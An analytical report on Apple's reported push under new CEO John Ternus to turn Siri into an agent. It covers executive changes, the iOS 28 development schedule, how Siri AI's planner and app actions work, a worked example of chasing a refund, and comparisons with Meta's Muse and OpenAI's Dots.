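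Ternus's performance on his first earnings call got poor reviews. Herrera thought he relied largely on prepared slogans, and quoted his line that "Apple is the greatest company in the world". MacDailyNews' *Apple CEO John Ternus criticized for delivering scripted first earnings call* (2026) relayed the complaint of an observer who had hoped to learn something about his philosophy. AppleInsider's *John Ternus enthuses about Apple's future on his first earnings call* (2026) was more favourable, and noted that Cook had also used his first call to say how good he felt about the company. Gene Munster, an investor in Apple, thought the company clearly did not want to talk about personalised agents, which he called "the biggest risk to the Apple ecosystem". He didn't explain the risk in that post, but people who let an agent do their shopping and check their bank statements have less reason to open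 the apps that help keep them on an iPhone.

### How this fits with the private meeting

Prior contrasted the private push that Gurman reported with Ternus's "carefully measured public stance" on the call. The two may contradict each other, or Ternus may simply have been discreet in front of investors. He may also have consistently wanted to move quickly once Apple has dealt with the risks.

Ternus's public comments on agents don't contradict his reported private view. He called agents promising and said that Apple could expand Siri substantially, and both statements are compatible with the reported demand for speed. By 3 November, AppleInsider was already saying that Apple wanted agentic tools in Siri AI. Ternus had more or less expressed that wish in public the week before, and Gurman's report added urgency, a possible date and a quarrel.

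Ternus's public remarks conflict more with Gurman's report on the subject of Apple's pace. Ternus said he really likes where the company is and that its new assistant is the one it always wanted, and he does not sound there like someone who thinks Apple lacks urgency. If Gurman's sources described his mood correctly, those remarks gave the public a rosier impression than he had himself. I would call them selective rather than false, since the first can refer to Apple's position and the second to the features it promised in 2024.

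Discretion is a good explanation for the selectiveness. American securities law forbids executives to mislead investors about anything important, but doesn't generally require them to reveal unfinished products or disagreements with their deputies. If Ternus had said on the call that his software division was too slow, he would have embarrassed Federighi, pleased competitors and quite possibly hurt the share price. Apple also had reason to keep quiet about an agent, because in 2024 it advertised a Siri that it could not deliver for two years. Ternus would have been reckless to do the same on his first call.

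The chief executive's reticence on the call is weak evidence about what he wants. If he was being discreet, he would have given a vague and cheerful answer about Siri's future whether he wanted an agent within months or had no plans for one.

Both sets of statements would fit a consistent wish to move quickly once the risks are handled. Ternus could want engineers to start on an agent at once and still refuse to release it until people can see what they are letting it do. Companies often rush development and take their time over release. But his concern about risk appears only in his public remarks, and no account of the private meeting has him attaching conditions about security or consent. Gurman portrays Federighi as worried about privacy and security, and Ternus as wanting to go faster.

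On the earnings call, Ternus made much the same argument that Gurman's sources describe as a reason for Federighi's reluctance. The two men may disagree less than the report suggests, and mostly about timing, or Ternus may have been giving the company's agreed answer, which Federighi's division may well have helped to write. The first explanation seems a little more likely to me, because Ternus had also talked about limits on what Siri should be in September, in a much less formal setting. But telling people not to fall in love with an assistant is very different from deciding how much access to give it.

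Ternus probably left out details about Apple's pace to be discreet, and his remarks about agents probably came from a real but loosely defined concern about access. There is little reason to think he misled anyone about the direction he wants for Siri.

The CEO's public statements are better evidence of Apple's commitments than of his feelings. He has said that users must know what access they grant, so he will face awkward questions if Apple releases an agent with a single vague permission screen. Federighi will face similar questions if Apple weakens the promise he made in June. Anonymous accounts of a meeting don't commit Apple to anything. But prepared remarks are poor evidence of frustration, internal deadlines or the balance of power between two executives, because nobody at Apple would approve a script that mentioned them. Even on-record statements about products can turn out wrong,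 as Apple's 2024 timetable for Siri did.

Neither Ternus nor Federighi seems to have responded publicly to the report or said anything new about agents since 8 November. Apple usually holds an earnings call around the end of January, and analysts, who learned little about Siri's roadmap in November, will presumably ask about it again.

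## What Ternus has changed at Apple

On 29 September, four weeks after Ternus became chief executive, Bloomberg published a long account of how he wanted to run Apple. It covered launch dates, managers and budgets, and was mostly about hardware. The fullest summary of it, MacTechNews' *Ternus baut Apple um*, doesn't mention Siri. If the pressure on Federighi in the autumn was part of a wider change at Apple, that change began with the plans Bloomberg described.

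### Faster launches and fewer managers

Apple has long launched most of its new products in spring and autumn. MacTechNews writes that Ternus wants to loosen that schedule so that each product goes on sale when it is ready, and that he wants the company to try more new kinds of product. AppleInsider's *More releases, more often will be the Apple way under CEO Ternus* (2026) describes a similar aim, with launches spread through the year instead of grouped into a few familiar events. iClarified's *Apple CEO John Ternus Pushes Faster Launches, Leaner Management [Report]* (2026) describes him as only "considering" the change.

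Launching products when they are ready can also mean launching them later. Apple would no longer hold a finished laptop for months until the next event, and it would not have to rush out an unfinished one. The rule could have helped Apple in 2024, when it gave a release date for a Siri it had not built.

Ternus also told staff that Apple had to achieve more with fewer people, and showed them a slide on how the workforce had changed each year. For 2027, according to MacTechNews, he plans smaller budget increases, a roughly constant headcount and less spending on marketing, and he wants product groups to deliver faster and more often. Apple had dismissed many managers in the preceding weeks and given them little time to find other jobs inside the company. Some executives were already complaining that work had become more hectic. iClarified adds that cuts in hardware engineering were beginning,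 though their size is unclear. A rumour of 5,000 layoffs in customer support seems to have been wrong, and Apple has reportedly shelved the idea of replacing some support staff with AI agents.

Hardware has changed the most. Johny Srouji, who used to run chip design, now runs all hardware as chief hardware officer. There are reportedly fewer management layers between engineers and the top, and designers work more closely with product developers. Ternus also brought back Laura Legro, a former vice president of hardware, who has become one of his closest confidants.

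But Bloomberg reported Srouji's new structure, with five teams for different areas, in April, when Cook was still chief executive. Ternus was then head of hardware engineering and Cook's chosen successor, so he very likely had a large say in it, but it is hard to count it as a change he made after taking over.

The same problem applies to the August job cuts. A week before the handover, Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Apple lays off staffers ahead of CEO change* that Apple had laid off roughly 200 people who worked on Siri and the Vision Pro headset. The cuts more or less closed a team that made games for the headset. Apple told Bloomberg that it was realigning some teams and would create new roles, and that a limited number of existing roles were affected. Apple had 166,000 full-time employees at the last count, so it was cutting about one job in 800. Oreskovic thought Apple timed the cuts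 to get some unpleasant work done before Ternus took over, so that he could start without being blamed for it.

Most of what people say Ternus has changed rests on Bloomberg's reporting, and Apple has confirmed little of it.

| Change | When it happened or was reported | Confirmed by Apple? |
|---|---|---|
| Srouji's promotion to head of all hardware | April 2026 | Yes |
| Job cuts around Siri and Vision Pro | August 2026 | Yes, but not the number |
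| More frequent launches, fewer management layers | September 2026 | No |
| Flat headcount and tighter budgets for 2027 | September 2026 | No |
| Dismissals of managers, cuts in hardware engineering | September 2026 | No |
| Longer coding period for iOS 28 | November 2026 | No |
| Pressure on Federighi over AI | November 2026 | No |

Both confirmed changes came before 1 September. The table's entries on what Ternus did as chief executive rely solely on unnamed sources, largely through the same reporter, so the September and November stories don't independently support each other.

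### The iOS 28 schedule

The change to the iOS schedule is the most specific of the reported changes, and the one that bears most directly on software.

Apple divides the work on each year's operating systems into three eight-week stages called M1, M2 and M3, according to mobiFlip's *Apple iOS 28* (2026). Until now engineers spent the first four weeks of a stage writing code for new features and the other four integrating those features into the operating system, which Apple calls "convergence", as MacRumors' *Apple Taking New Approach to Developing iOS 28 and macOS 28* (2026) explains. Teams build features separately, and a feature that works alone can break when combined with others. For example, if one team teaches Siri to send a reminder about an unpaid refund while another rewrites the way the phone handles notifications, they find out during convergence whether the reminder still appears.

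The first stage of iOS 28 development still lasted eight weeks, but engineers had six weeks instead of four for coding and exploring ideas, and two instead of four for convergence, when they fit the features together. Employees reportedly like the change because they can try more ideas before committing to them, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple CEO Ternus adjusts iOS 28, macOS 28 development timelines* (2026).

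The second stage was due to begin on 9 November, when Apple was expected to start deciding which features customers would get. A public beta should follow around June 2027 and the finished version in September.

It is unclear whether the later stages will use the new split. mobiFlip writes as if it now applies generally, while MacDailyNews describes it only for the first stage. If the other two stages return to four weeks of coding and four of integration, the year's coding time rises from 12 weeks to 14. If all three change, it rises to 18 weeks and integration time falls to six.

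A longer period for exploring ideas is compatible with the demand for speed because the total stays at eight weeks, so nothing arrives later. A team with four weeks will pick a feature it knows it can build in that time. With six, it can attempt something harder, find out fairly early that it doesn't work, and still have time for something else. Each version of Apple's software would then include bigger changes. Ternus reportedly asked Federighi for something close to this when he wanted Apple to go beyond the necessary improvements to Siri.

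Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple stellt angeblich Entwicklung von iOS 28 um*, writes that much better coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, apparently made the new schedule possible. iMagazine's *Ternus chce szybszych aktualizacji oprogramowania* (2026) traces that explanation to a guess by 9to5Mac, so it probably didn't come from Gurman's sources. The guess is plausible, because these tools are good at the tedious work of finding which of several hundred changes broke something. They also cost money, and two days before its article on the schedule, iMagazine ran a headline about Apple restricting AI use and cutting its engineers' budgets. Apple may therefore be relying on coding agents while limiting their use.

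If the guess is wrong, or the tools don't help enough, there will probably be more bugs. That would be a particular problem for an agent. An assistant that chases a refund has to work with the mail app, notifications, perhaps the shop's own app, and whatever keeps it running in the background. Much of the difficulty is in getting these to work together, and two weeks is a short time to test that.

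It is also unclear whether the schedule was Ternus's idea. MacDailyNews says Apple made the change under his direction, whereas the MacRumors summary credits only Apple. If the second stage began on 9 November and the first took eight weeks, the first began around 14 September, the day Apple released iOS 27. Ternus had then been in charge for two weeks. He could have ordered the change that quickly, or before he took over, but Federighi's division could equally have planned it over the summer.

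Gurman wrote on 8 November that the private meeting with Federighi came "in recent weeks", so it probably took place after the new schedule had started. If so, the meeting didn't lead to the schedule. Federighi must at least have accepted the change, since his engineers were working to it. The new schedule also gives them more room for their own ideas, which doesn't quite fit the description of him as a manager who leaves no room for anyone else's. Blake (2026), in *Apple’s iOS 28 Development Gets an Early Shake-Up*, notes that the internal changes remain unconfirmed.

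### Who would build an agentic Siri

Rockwell, vice president of Siri engineering, runs the assistant, and Subramanya, vice president of AI, runs the models behind it. Both report to Federighi, who reports to Ternus. Sebastien Marineau's name also comes up repeatedly. 凤凰网's *古尔曼：苹果Siri负责人罗克韦尔考虑2027年卸任* (2026) describes him as Federighi's deputy.

An agent would need all of them. Rockwell's engineers would presumably have to make Siri remember a task and return to it days later. Subramanya's group would supply a model that can plan the steps. The group is also responsible for AI safety and evaluation, which matter more once the assistant acts without being asked each time.

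Ternus inherited this arrangement. When Apple took Siri away from Giannandrea in 2025, it also moved robotics to Ternus, then its hardware chief, according to AppleInsider. Fortune reported that senior executives were confident he could run the robotics project. He therefore had some responsibility for AI-related work before he became chief executive, though Apple didn't emphasize this when it announced his appointment.

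Rockwell's role may be the least secure part of these changes. He "continues to seriously consider stepping down", according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri Boss May Leave* (2026), and could leave Apple altogether next year. Gurman called his possible exit a major blow. Rockwell's unfinished work on the new Siri was one reason to expect him to stay, but that reason has mostly gone since the September release.

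Accounts differ on who would replace him. MacRumors writes that responsibility for Siri would probably fall to one of two people. Rechsteiner writes that Subramanya and Marineau would divide the work, and 凤凰网 also says they would share some of it. Prior writes that Subramanya would have the main responsibility, with Marineau alongside him.

Apple's model builders and software engineers have already argued over who was to blame for the poor performance of the company's models on its devices. If two people ran Siri, they could have the same argument about an agent. Federighi now oversees both groups and could settle it, but that would give even more decisions to a manager whose staff reportedly find him too involved already.

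If Rockwell left, Apple would also lose an executive who was proposing an AI-driven interface in about 2019, when Federighi thought the idea was wrong. If Ternus wants Siri to become more ambitious, he presumably wants Rockwell to stay.

His exit is not certain. In December 2025 Gurman reported that Srouji might leave Apple. Rechsteiner points out that Srouji promptly contradicted the report in an internal memo and is now in charge of all Apple's hardware. The report may still have been true when it was published, because people do consider leaving and then stay, sometimes after a promotion. But the case shows that such a report is weak evidence of what will happen.

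Rechsteiner also mentions that people inside Apple reportedly see Marineau as a possible successor to Federighi. According to iMagazine, though, succession planning is a very low priority for Federighi.

Neither Rockwell nor Subramanya seems to have changed jobs since 8 November. On 22 November, MacRumors' *Gurman* (2026) reported that Apple's recent Siri layoffs affected employees who worked on the assistant's older infrastructure but not those on its newer AI systems. These may be the August cuts or a later round. The description fits August, when, according to *Apple's AI Push*, Apple cut about 100 jobs across Siri and software teams because the new Siri's architecture required different skills. Apple was also creating positions for the next version of the assistant. The team working on an agent may therefore be growing even as Siri loses people, though nobody outside Apple seems to know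 by how much.

### Is it about speed or about AI?

Gurman's own wording supports both readings. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) quotes the passage about the meeting on his blog. In it, Ternus pushes Federighi to "accelerate the company's road map", which could describe any of his demands since September. But he is frustrated by "a reluctance to embrace AI with the same urgency as competitors", and that is a complaint about one subject. (The passage also mentions the "dismissal" of Apple's former AI leader. Montoro's use of that word, counted as a mistake earlier, therefore goes back to Gurman, although Apple has never used it.)

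The push for speed clearly extends across the company. It began in hardware, so its spread to software is unsurprising. Six weeks before the November report, Ternus reportedly wanted more launches from teams that weren't growing. MacDailyNews' *Wall Street analysts hold constructive views on Apple’s engineering-focused approach under Ternus* (2026), which collected that month's research notes, also described him as stressing faster products.

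The complaint about reluctance is different, because no comparable report has Ternus saying the same to Srouji about the hardware teams. In software he seems to have found both a slow schedule and a disagreement about what Apple should build. Federighi also runs the area where Apple is furthest behind its rivals, and Cook had already pressed him about it. So the pressure on Federighi looks like part of a general demand for speed that is stronger for AI.

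AI is nevertheless where Ternus has changed least. He has kept the executives he inherited there and hasn't announced a new structure. That may well be wise, because Apple replaced its head of AI in December 2025 and restructured the Siri teams in August 2026, and another reorganization so soon could delay work by months while people worked out whom they reported to. However, Prior quotes Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, saying that Apple should "redo its entire software team", though Ternus has shown no sign of wanting to do so.

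Ternus also spends a good deal of his limited time on design. By early October he was working directly with Apple's hardware and software designers several times a week, and Apple wasn't looking for a design chief from outside, according to iClarified's *John Ternus Emerges as Apple's De Facto Design Chief [Gurman]* (2026). Burkhardt notes in *John Ternus is taking a more 'hands-on' role in Apple's design teams* (2026) that Apple has not really had a design leader since Jony Ive left in 2019.

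Bloomberg Businessweek's profile of Ternus on the eve of the handover had "AI as Job No. 1" in its headline. The technology writer Michael Parekh (2026), who summarised the profile in *AI*, also reports that the handover from Cook would be gradual. In October, Ternus himself said "job one" was respect for the user and beneficial products. Neither phrase is strong evidence of his priorities, since executives and headline writers readily call things a top priority.

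Two weeks after the report on Federighi, Gurman wrote that employees had yet to notice a major difference in how Apple operates, despite the efforts to speed up development and spread significant releases across the year, according to MacRumors. This is the best evidence against a dramatic change, and it fits Srouji's statement to Wired in October that the culture wasn't going to change. That is a slightly odd claim from the head of the division that has changed most, but he may mean that Apple can rearrange its teams and still work in much the same way.

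Change is already under way at Apple, where managers lost their jobs in September. But most products that Apple will sell in 2027 were in development before Ternus took over, and a decision to give engineers two more weeks won't reach customers until next summer. After less than three months, employees would see changes to reporting lines and budgets well before they saw Apple move faster.

On the available evidence, Ternus cares most about getting more products out of the same number of people and being closely involved in product design. He seems least satisfied with AI, which makes it important to him, but he hasn't yet made visible decisions about it like those he has reportedly made elsewhere. The 2027 budget could change that if he exempts the Siri and model teams from the flat headcount. Rockwell's departure could too, because Ternus would then have to approve a new head of Siri or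 decide to do without one.

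## What Siri can do now and what an agent would add

On 3 November, the day after Ternus told analysts that Siri was "primarily request-based today", Apple gave developers a test version of iOS 27.3. It lets Siri do much more with each request, but Siri still stops when it finishes the request.

### One request, step by step

At the June conference, Apple engineer Dan Niemeyer showed developers how to connect an app to Siri AI. He used UnicornChat, a sample messaging app in which people chat with unicorns, including one called Bubbles. Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* includes the request "email my wife this reply from Bubbles", which uses nearly every part of the system.

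Siri first uses a language model to work out that the user wants to find a message and a person, and then send the message to that person. The app's developer doesn't have to handle language at this stage.

The orchestrator then chooses what will handle the request. Apple has given it five models to draw on.

| Model | Where it runs | Size or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | 3 billion parameters |
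| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On newer, more powerful devices | 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple chips | The main server model, built for speed and efficiency |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple chips | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Private Cloud Compute, on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning and "agentic tool use" |

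Sullivan said the top model was built for Apple's hardware, but Apple says it optimised the model for Nvidia's chips. Apple mentions agents only in connection with Cloud Pro, so an agentic Siri would probably do much of its planning on servers, even if the phone could handle simple checks.

Next, Siri has to identify "my wife" and the message "this reply" refers to. It looks up people, messages and other personal content in the Spotlight index, a searchable catalogue of what is on the device. The index can match by meaning as well as by exact words, so if you ask for the messages with Flare about movies, Siri can find one that mentions a film's title but never uses the word "movie".

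Some content can't go into the index because there is too much of it, it sits on a company's server, or it changes too often. For this content, Siri passes the user's words to the app, which runs its own search without the index's ability to match by meaning. A shop's record of a refund may well be in this group.

"This reply" refers to something on the screen. UnicornChat's developer has labelled each row of the conversation with the message it represents, so Siri can identify which one the user is looking at. The app also describes the message in a form other apps can read. Siri passes it to the mail app and sends it using an app action, an operation the mail app's developer has made available.

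Siri may ask for confirmation before it sends anything. Developers can't use Apple's programming tools to build a messaging app that lets Siri send messages unless Siri can also draft them, because some requests need the user's approval first. According to *iOS 27 readiness*, which draws on another Apple session, the system asks before actions that destroy something or affect shared content, and developers can block risky actions while the device is locked. Developers can make Apple's default rules stricter but not looser. In Niemeyer's demonstration, Siri sent a message to Glow without opening the app, and he mentioned no confirmation, so Siri apparently doesn't ask every time.

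According to Apple, the Spotlight index and the App Toolbox, which carries out actions inside apps, work entirely on the device. But for a server model to write an email based on an old message, the relevant part of that message would presumably have to be sent to the server, though Apple's usual privacy promise still covers it.

### What iOS 27.3 adds

In the first release of Siri AI, other companies' apps could offer Siri only actions that fitted Apple's templates. These covered 13 areas, such as mail, maps and calendars (Rijo, 2026, *Apple opens Siri AI to all developers, but apps can't ship it*). Siri could send a WhatsApp message, but a shop could not easily add an action for looking up a return.

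The 27.3 preview removes that restriction. A developer describes an action and the information it needs, and marks the action as a tool for Siri. The user can then ask for it in ordinary words, often without naming the app. For instance, if a ride-sharing app is showing a journey in progress, Siri will understand "change the ride address", according to a comment by Benjamin Mayo collected in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026). Apple's examples of custom actions are checking a delivery, booking a reservation and placing an order.

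For requests with several steps, developers can supply "skills", which are written instructions for combining actions. A skill can specify which actions Siri should use and in what order, how to choose between similar items, and what not to do. *Siri AI’s Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious* (Viticci, 2026) gives Apple's example of a request to send your favourite sneakers to your partner. Siri finds the shoes in a shopping app and the partner in Contacts, then sends the details through a messaging app.

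Viticci also found three skills from Apple itself in the beta, including one that teaches Siri to select and edit text in Notes. The skills for managing files explain Apple's actions by comparing them with commands programmers type into a terminal, presumably because the model had seen many of those in training.

Apple's code calls the part of Siri that uses these skills the "agentic planner". Despite its name, the planner loads a skill's instructions "for the current turn", meaning a single exchange with the user, though it can plan a fairly long series of actions within that exchange. Voorhees (2026), in *Notes from Apple’s Siri AI Labs*, reports from Apple's developer sessions that a skill can chain up to 32 tool calls, each app can offer at most 40 tools, and requests using these tools will run through Private Cloud Compute.

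Apple has also added actions to 15 of its own apps. Siri can now unsubscribe you from a mailing list or recall an email you just sent, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Gets More Capable in iOS 27.3* (2026). It can also archive files unopened for a year, schedule messages and manage Safari's tabs.

Developers were mostly delighted. Greg Pierce, one of the developers Tsai quotes, had not expected the change before the next developer conference. Rui Carmo, who can't use Siri AI on an iPhone in the European Union, found the announcement "vaguely insulting".

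Levytam (2026) reports in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* that developers can test their actions internally now but can't submit apps that use them to the App Store until spring 2027. 송 reports that support is expected to reach the public with iOS 27.5 or 27.6, before the June conference. When Rijo wrote, Apple had not published the terms developers will have to accept, and it had warned that how Siri handles their actions could still change.

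Apple had not released iOS 27.3 to the public by the start of December. It issued a third beta on 30 November, and MacDailyNews' *What’s new in Apple’s third betas of iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3* (2026) expected the finished version in the first half of December. Voorhees had guessed January, based on past years. The third beta fixed a privacy bug that had let Siri show content from apps that required Face ID or a passcode without asking for either.

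### How well Siri AI works

In June, Apple published tests in which its staff compared answers from the new models with answers from the 2025 versions, judging qualities such as truthfulness and whether the answers followed instructions. On general text, graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7 percent of prompts and its predecessor on 8.7 percent. They preferred the new small on-device model on 45.6 percent and its predecessor on 23.3 percent. Graders presumably had no preference on the rest. Overall satisfaction with text answers was roughly 10 percent higher for Cloud Pro than for AFM 3 Cloud.

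These are large improvements, but Apple was comparing its models with its own earlier ones, which had done so badly that Apple went to Google for help. The tests also measured the quality of answers. They don't show how often Siri picks the right message, sends it to the right person, or completes a request that involves three apps, all of which an agent would need to do.

Viticci (2026) gives the most thorough hands-on account in *iOS and iPadOS 27*. He uses agents for much of his own work and was unimpressed with Siri AI at first. He found its models "subpar" for anything beyond a simple question and didn't expect Siri to replace ChatGPT for him. He later called it a breath of fresh air, mainly because it is built into the phone, has information about its owner and can use the owner's apps. He thought it had very little in common with assistants that offer memory and long-running tasks.

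*The New Siri AI*, a review written during the summer beta, is more favorable. It says the new version "wipes the floor with old Siri", and the reviewer had started using it in place of other chatbots. The review rates Siri strongest on general knowledge, solid on questions about personal data and competent at actions, with some bugs. Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* called it "practical but plain".

These reviewers used Siri for weeks and described what they saw, but none ran a fixed set of tasks and counted the failures. They mostly agree that Siri AI is much better than the old Siri and is most useful for the information it has about its owner. *The New Siri AI* ranks actions last, which is less encouraging for an agent, since it would take many actions without anyone watching.

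### Chasing a refund for three weeks

Suppose you send a pair of boots back to a shop. On day 1 the shop emails you to promise a refund within 14 days. The money doesn't come, so on day 15 somebody has to write to the shop. On day 17 it asks for proof of postage, and somebody has to find the photo you took of the receipt. The shop pays on day 21.

Siri AI can probably help with almost all of this if you ask at the right moments. On day 1 it can find the shop's email and set a reminder for day 15. When the reminder appears, it can check your inbox and draft a complaint, and on day 17 it can look for the photo. You would need to make perhaps five requests in three weeks, which is little trouble for one refund but a burden if you are also waiting for a plumber, a visa and a reply from your child's school.

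An agent would make those requests unnecessary, but Siri would first have to store the goal, including the amount you want refunded, the card it should go to, when it is due, and what counts as success or a reason to give up. The Siri app already saves conversations and copies them to your other devices, so your words on day 1 would still be there on day 15. But Apple describes this as a way for people to return to a conversation and doesn't mention Siri doing so by itself.

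Siri would also need something to trigger it, such as a date or a new email. Apple already has some features that do this. Its Shortcuts app has long let people run a series of actions at a set time, and eWeek's *iOS 27 Could Bring Apple’s Biggest AI Upgrade Yet to iPhone* lists a "Notify Me" feature in Safari among the new agentic abilities. But app actions normally have only 30 seconds to finish, according to the notes for developers in *Siri AI*. Developers can extend this by showing the action's progress on the screen, which is more suitable for a long upload than for a three-week wait. In June a developer asked on Apple's forum, in *App Intents*, how an action could report back minutes after it started, but for a refund it would need to report back days later.

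The agent would also have to keep a record of what it had done. The Spotlight index may hold the complaint that Siri drafted on day 15, but the agent's record must also show that it was the first complaint, that you approved a polite tone, and that the shop has two more days to answer. Otherwise the agent could easily send another complaint the next morning.

Apple is developing a "Memory Graph" to give Siri AI personal context, according to an early November headline that the site iClarified carried beside Levytam's *Apple Could Turn Siri AI Into an Autonomous Agent in 2027 [Gurman]* (2026). That sounds like a store of facts about the owner, such as where she works and who her children are. It would help an agent, but it wouldn't necessarily keep a record of unfinished tasks.

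A patient user could do part of this with Shortcuts. In iOS 27 it can store data between runs and pass text to one of Apple's models, so you could probably build a shortcut that checks your email every morning and notes whether the refund has arrived. But you would have to plan every step yourself, and the shortcut would be of little use when the shop asked on day 17 for something you had not foreseen.

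That unexpected reply is an ordinary problem, and it shows why an agent must be able to recover when things go wrong. The agent might also have matched the wrong order, written to an address that doesn't accept replies, or found that the shop had issued a voucher instead of money. Skills help a little because developers can warn Siri about likely confusions, and a skill can return a follow-up question. With today's Siri, though, the user usually has to notice the mistake and ask again. An agent working on day 17 would have to detect by itself that its plan no longer fitted the situation.

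Even when an agent knows what to do, it needs rules for when to ask. Apple's confirmations are designed for someone who has just made a request and is holding the phone. If an agent wants to email the shop at three in the morning, it can wait until you wake up or rely on permission you gave on the first day. If it always waits for your approval, it will pester you. If it relies on the old permission, you need to have understood what you were allowing, which was Ternus's concern on the earnings call. A sensible arrangement might let it read without asking, but require it to ask before its first message to the shop and every time before accepting a voucher.

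The agent would also depend on the shop, because Siri can use an app's actions only if the developer provides them. Apple tells developers that Siri will help them reach customers, but a shop has more reason to let Siri place orders than to let it request refunds. Some rival assistants can act without the developer's help by reading the screen and pressing buttons as a person would. 송 reports that Apple has no such tool, so without the shop's cooperation Siri would mostly have to rely on email.

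### How small errors add up

A three-week refund could easily take 20 steps. If each step succeeds 98 percent of the time, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent, so the agent would fail on about one refund in three. At 99.5 percent per step, the chance of success rises to about 90 percent. For a skill that used all 32 of its permitted tool calls, the chance would be about 52 percent at the lower per-step rate and 85 percent at the higher one.

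These percentages are illustrative, since none of the tests above gives a success rate for each of Siri's steps. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, which isn't quite true of a refund. If Siri misses the shop's reply on Tuesday, it may find the reply on Wednesday. If each check succeeds 98 percent of the time and errors are independent, Siri would miss the reply two days in a row only once in 2,500 times. But if it missed the reply because it misclassified the shop's emails as advertising, it would probably do so every day until you noticed.

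Catching errors can therefore help as much as avoiding them. An agent that succeeds at 98 percent of its steps and repairs three-quarters of its failures does as well over 20 steps as one that succeeds at 99.5 percent and repairs none. Apple could improve its agent considerably without a better model by having it check its own work. Some mistakes can't be repaired, though, such as accepting a voucher or sending a photo of your bank statement to the wrong company. Siri should ask before doing such things, although each question makes it slightly less useful.

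### Is 2027 realistic?

Gurman's estimate that Siri could become more like an agent "as early as next year" looks reasonable for some of these parts. Apple already has scheduled actions, stored data and a planner that can combine many steps. Joining them so that Siri can keep track of a goal and check it every morning would take a lot of work, but Apple's engineers know how to do it. The reported memory project would help with another part if it succeeds.

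Recovering from errors and knowing when to ask will probably take longer to develop, because Apple has to see how an agent behaves over weeks. A complete test of a three-week refund takes three weeks unless the engineers use a simulated inbox and a sped-up clock. They surely will, but a simulation probably won't include all the ways a shop can be unhelpful. In the first stage of the new iOS 28 schedule, engineers have two weeks to fit features together, which is less time than a real-time test of that refund would take.

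Other companies' apps will also be late. If they can't use the new app actions until spring 2027, Apple will have only a few months of experience with them before iOS 28 comes out in September. An agent restricted to Apple's own apps could be ready sooner and could still track a refund by email.

Apple's record on Siri is a reason to expect delay. Apple announced a new Siri in June 2024 and released it 27 months later. For much of that time it lacked a good enough model, and it threw away a version that worked, so the rebuild is a better guide to how long an agent would take. Rockwell's team chose the new design sometime after he took over in March 2025 and released it in September 2026, which means the work took about 9 to 18 months. If Apple started on an agent in November 2026 and worked at the same pace, it would finish between August 2027 and May 2028.

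The 27.3 preview is the best evidence for optimism. Apple opened Siri to every kind of app less than two months after releasing it, earlier than at least one experienced developer expected. This partly answers Chawake's worry about Apple's slow releases, since Apple made a major change to Siri between yearly versions. But Apple announced the change months before customers could use most of it, and it could do the same with an agent, demonstrating it in June 2027 and releasing the useful parts in 2028.

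An agent would also cost money to run. Apple's daily limits on server-based features start with iOS 27.3, according to MacStories, and an agent that checked ten tasks every morning could use up much of a user's allowance before the user asked for anything. Apple could run the simple checks on the phone, charge for the agent, or limit the number of tasks.

Apple therefore seems slightly more likely than not to release a limited agent in 2027. The agent would probably watch for a few kinds of event in Apple's own apps, remember a few goals, and ask before it sent anything. Before 2028, Apple seems unlikely to release a Siri that could take over the whole refund on day 1, handle the shop's app and the unexpected request for a receipt, and get the money back by day 21. Apple could market either version as "more like an agent", so it could meet Gurman's date with the limited one, even though you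 would still have to find the receipt yourself.

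## The rival agents Apple is measured against

If Apple releases even a limited agent in autumn 2027, it will be about a year behind Meta. Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026, a week after Ternus became chief executive and six days before Apple released the new Siri. OpenAI introduced Dots three weeks later. *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. Ternus reportedly complained that Apple lacked its competitors' urgency, probably soon after two or three of them had launched agents within about six weeks.

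### Muse and Dots

Meta built Muse for people who have never used an agent. At launch, adults in the United States could message it in its own app or in WhatsApp (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Associated Press). The user gives Muse a goal, such as booking a trip or setting up a business, and Muse helps make a plan, then "advances the work on its own". It can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for the user.

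Muse does all this on a computer in Meta's data centres. Meta's *Introducing Muse* says the agent has a "dedicated secure computer with its own browser". *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Muse starts a job once the user has authorised it, and that a second agent, Sentinel, helps to stop it doing anything online that the user hasn't approved.

Muse is free. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta has promised to keep people's conversations with the agent separate from advertising. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said the company will take a cut of transactions instead, which gives it more reason to make Muse excellent at buying products than at returning them.

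OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes Dots as "always-on agents built to handle everything", but the company aimed them at work first. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported that each Dot works on a separate computer in the cloud, where it can browse the web, and can use over 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins. The Japanese version of the announcement, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that owners can reach a Dot by text message or voice call.

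On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan and offered more household examples. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that finds that a TV you bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once you approve. This is similar to the refund for the boots, except that the Dot also identifies the task by itself.

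| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 8 September 2026 | 29 September 2026 |
| Where people can get it | The United States at launch; not in Europe by early December | Most of the world, including Europe since 2 December |
| Price | Free | $20 a month on Plus; from $100 a month on Pro, the only personal plan with Dots at launch |
| Services it can use | Websites, email and shopping services including Shopify, Expedia and PayPal | Websites and more than 4,000 apps |
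| When it asks | Before it starts a job | Before sensitive actions and every purchase |

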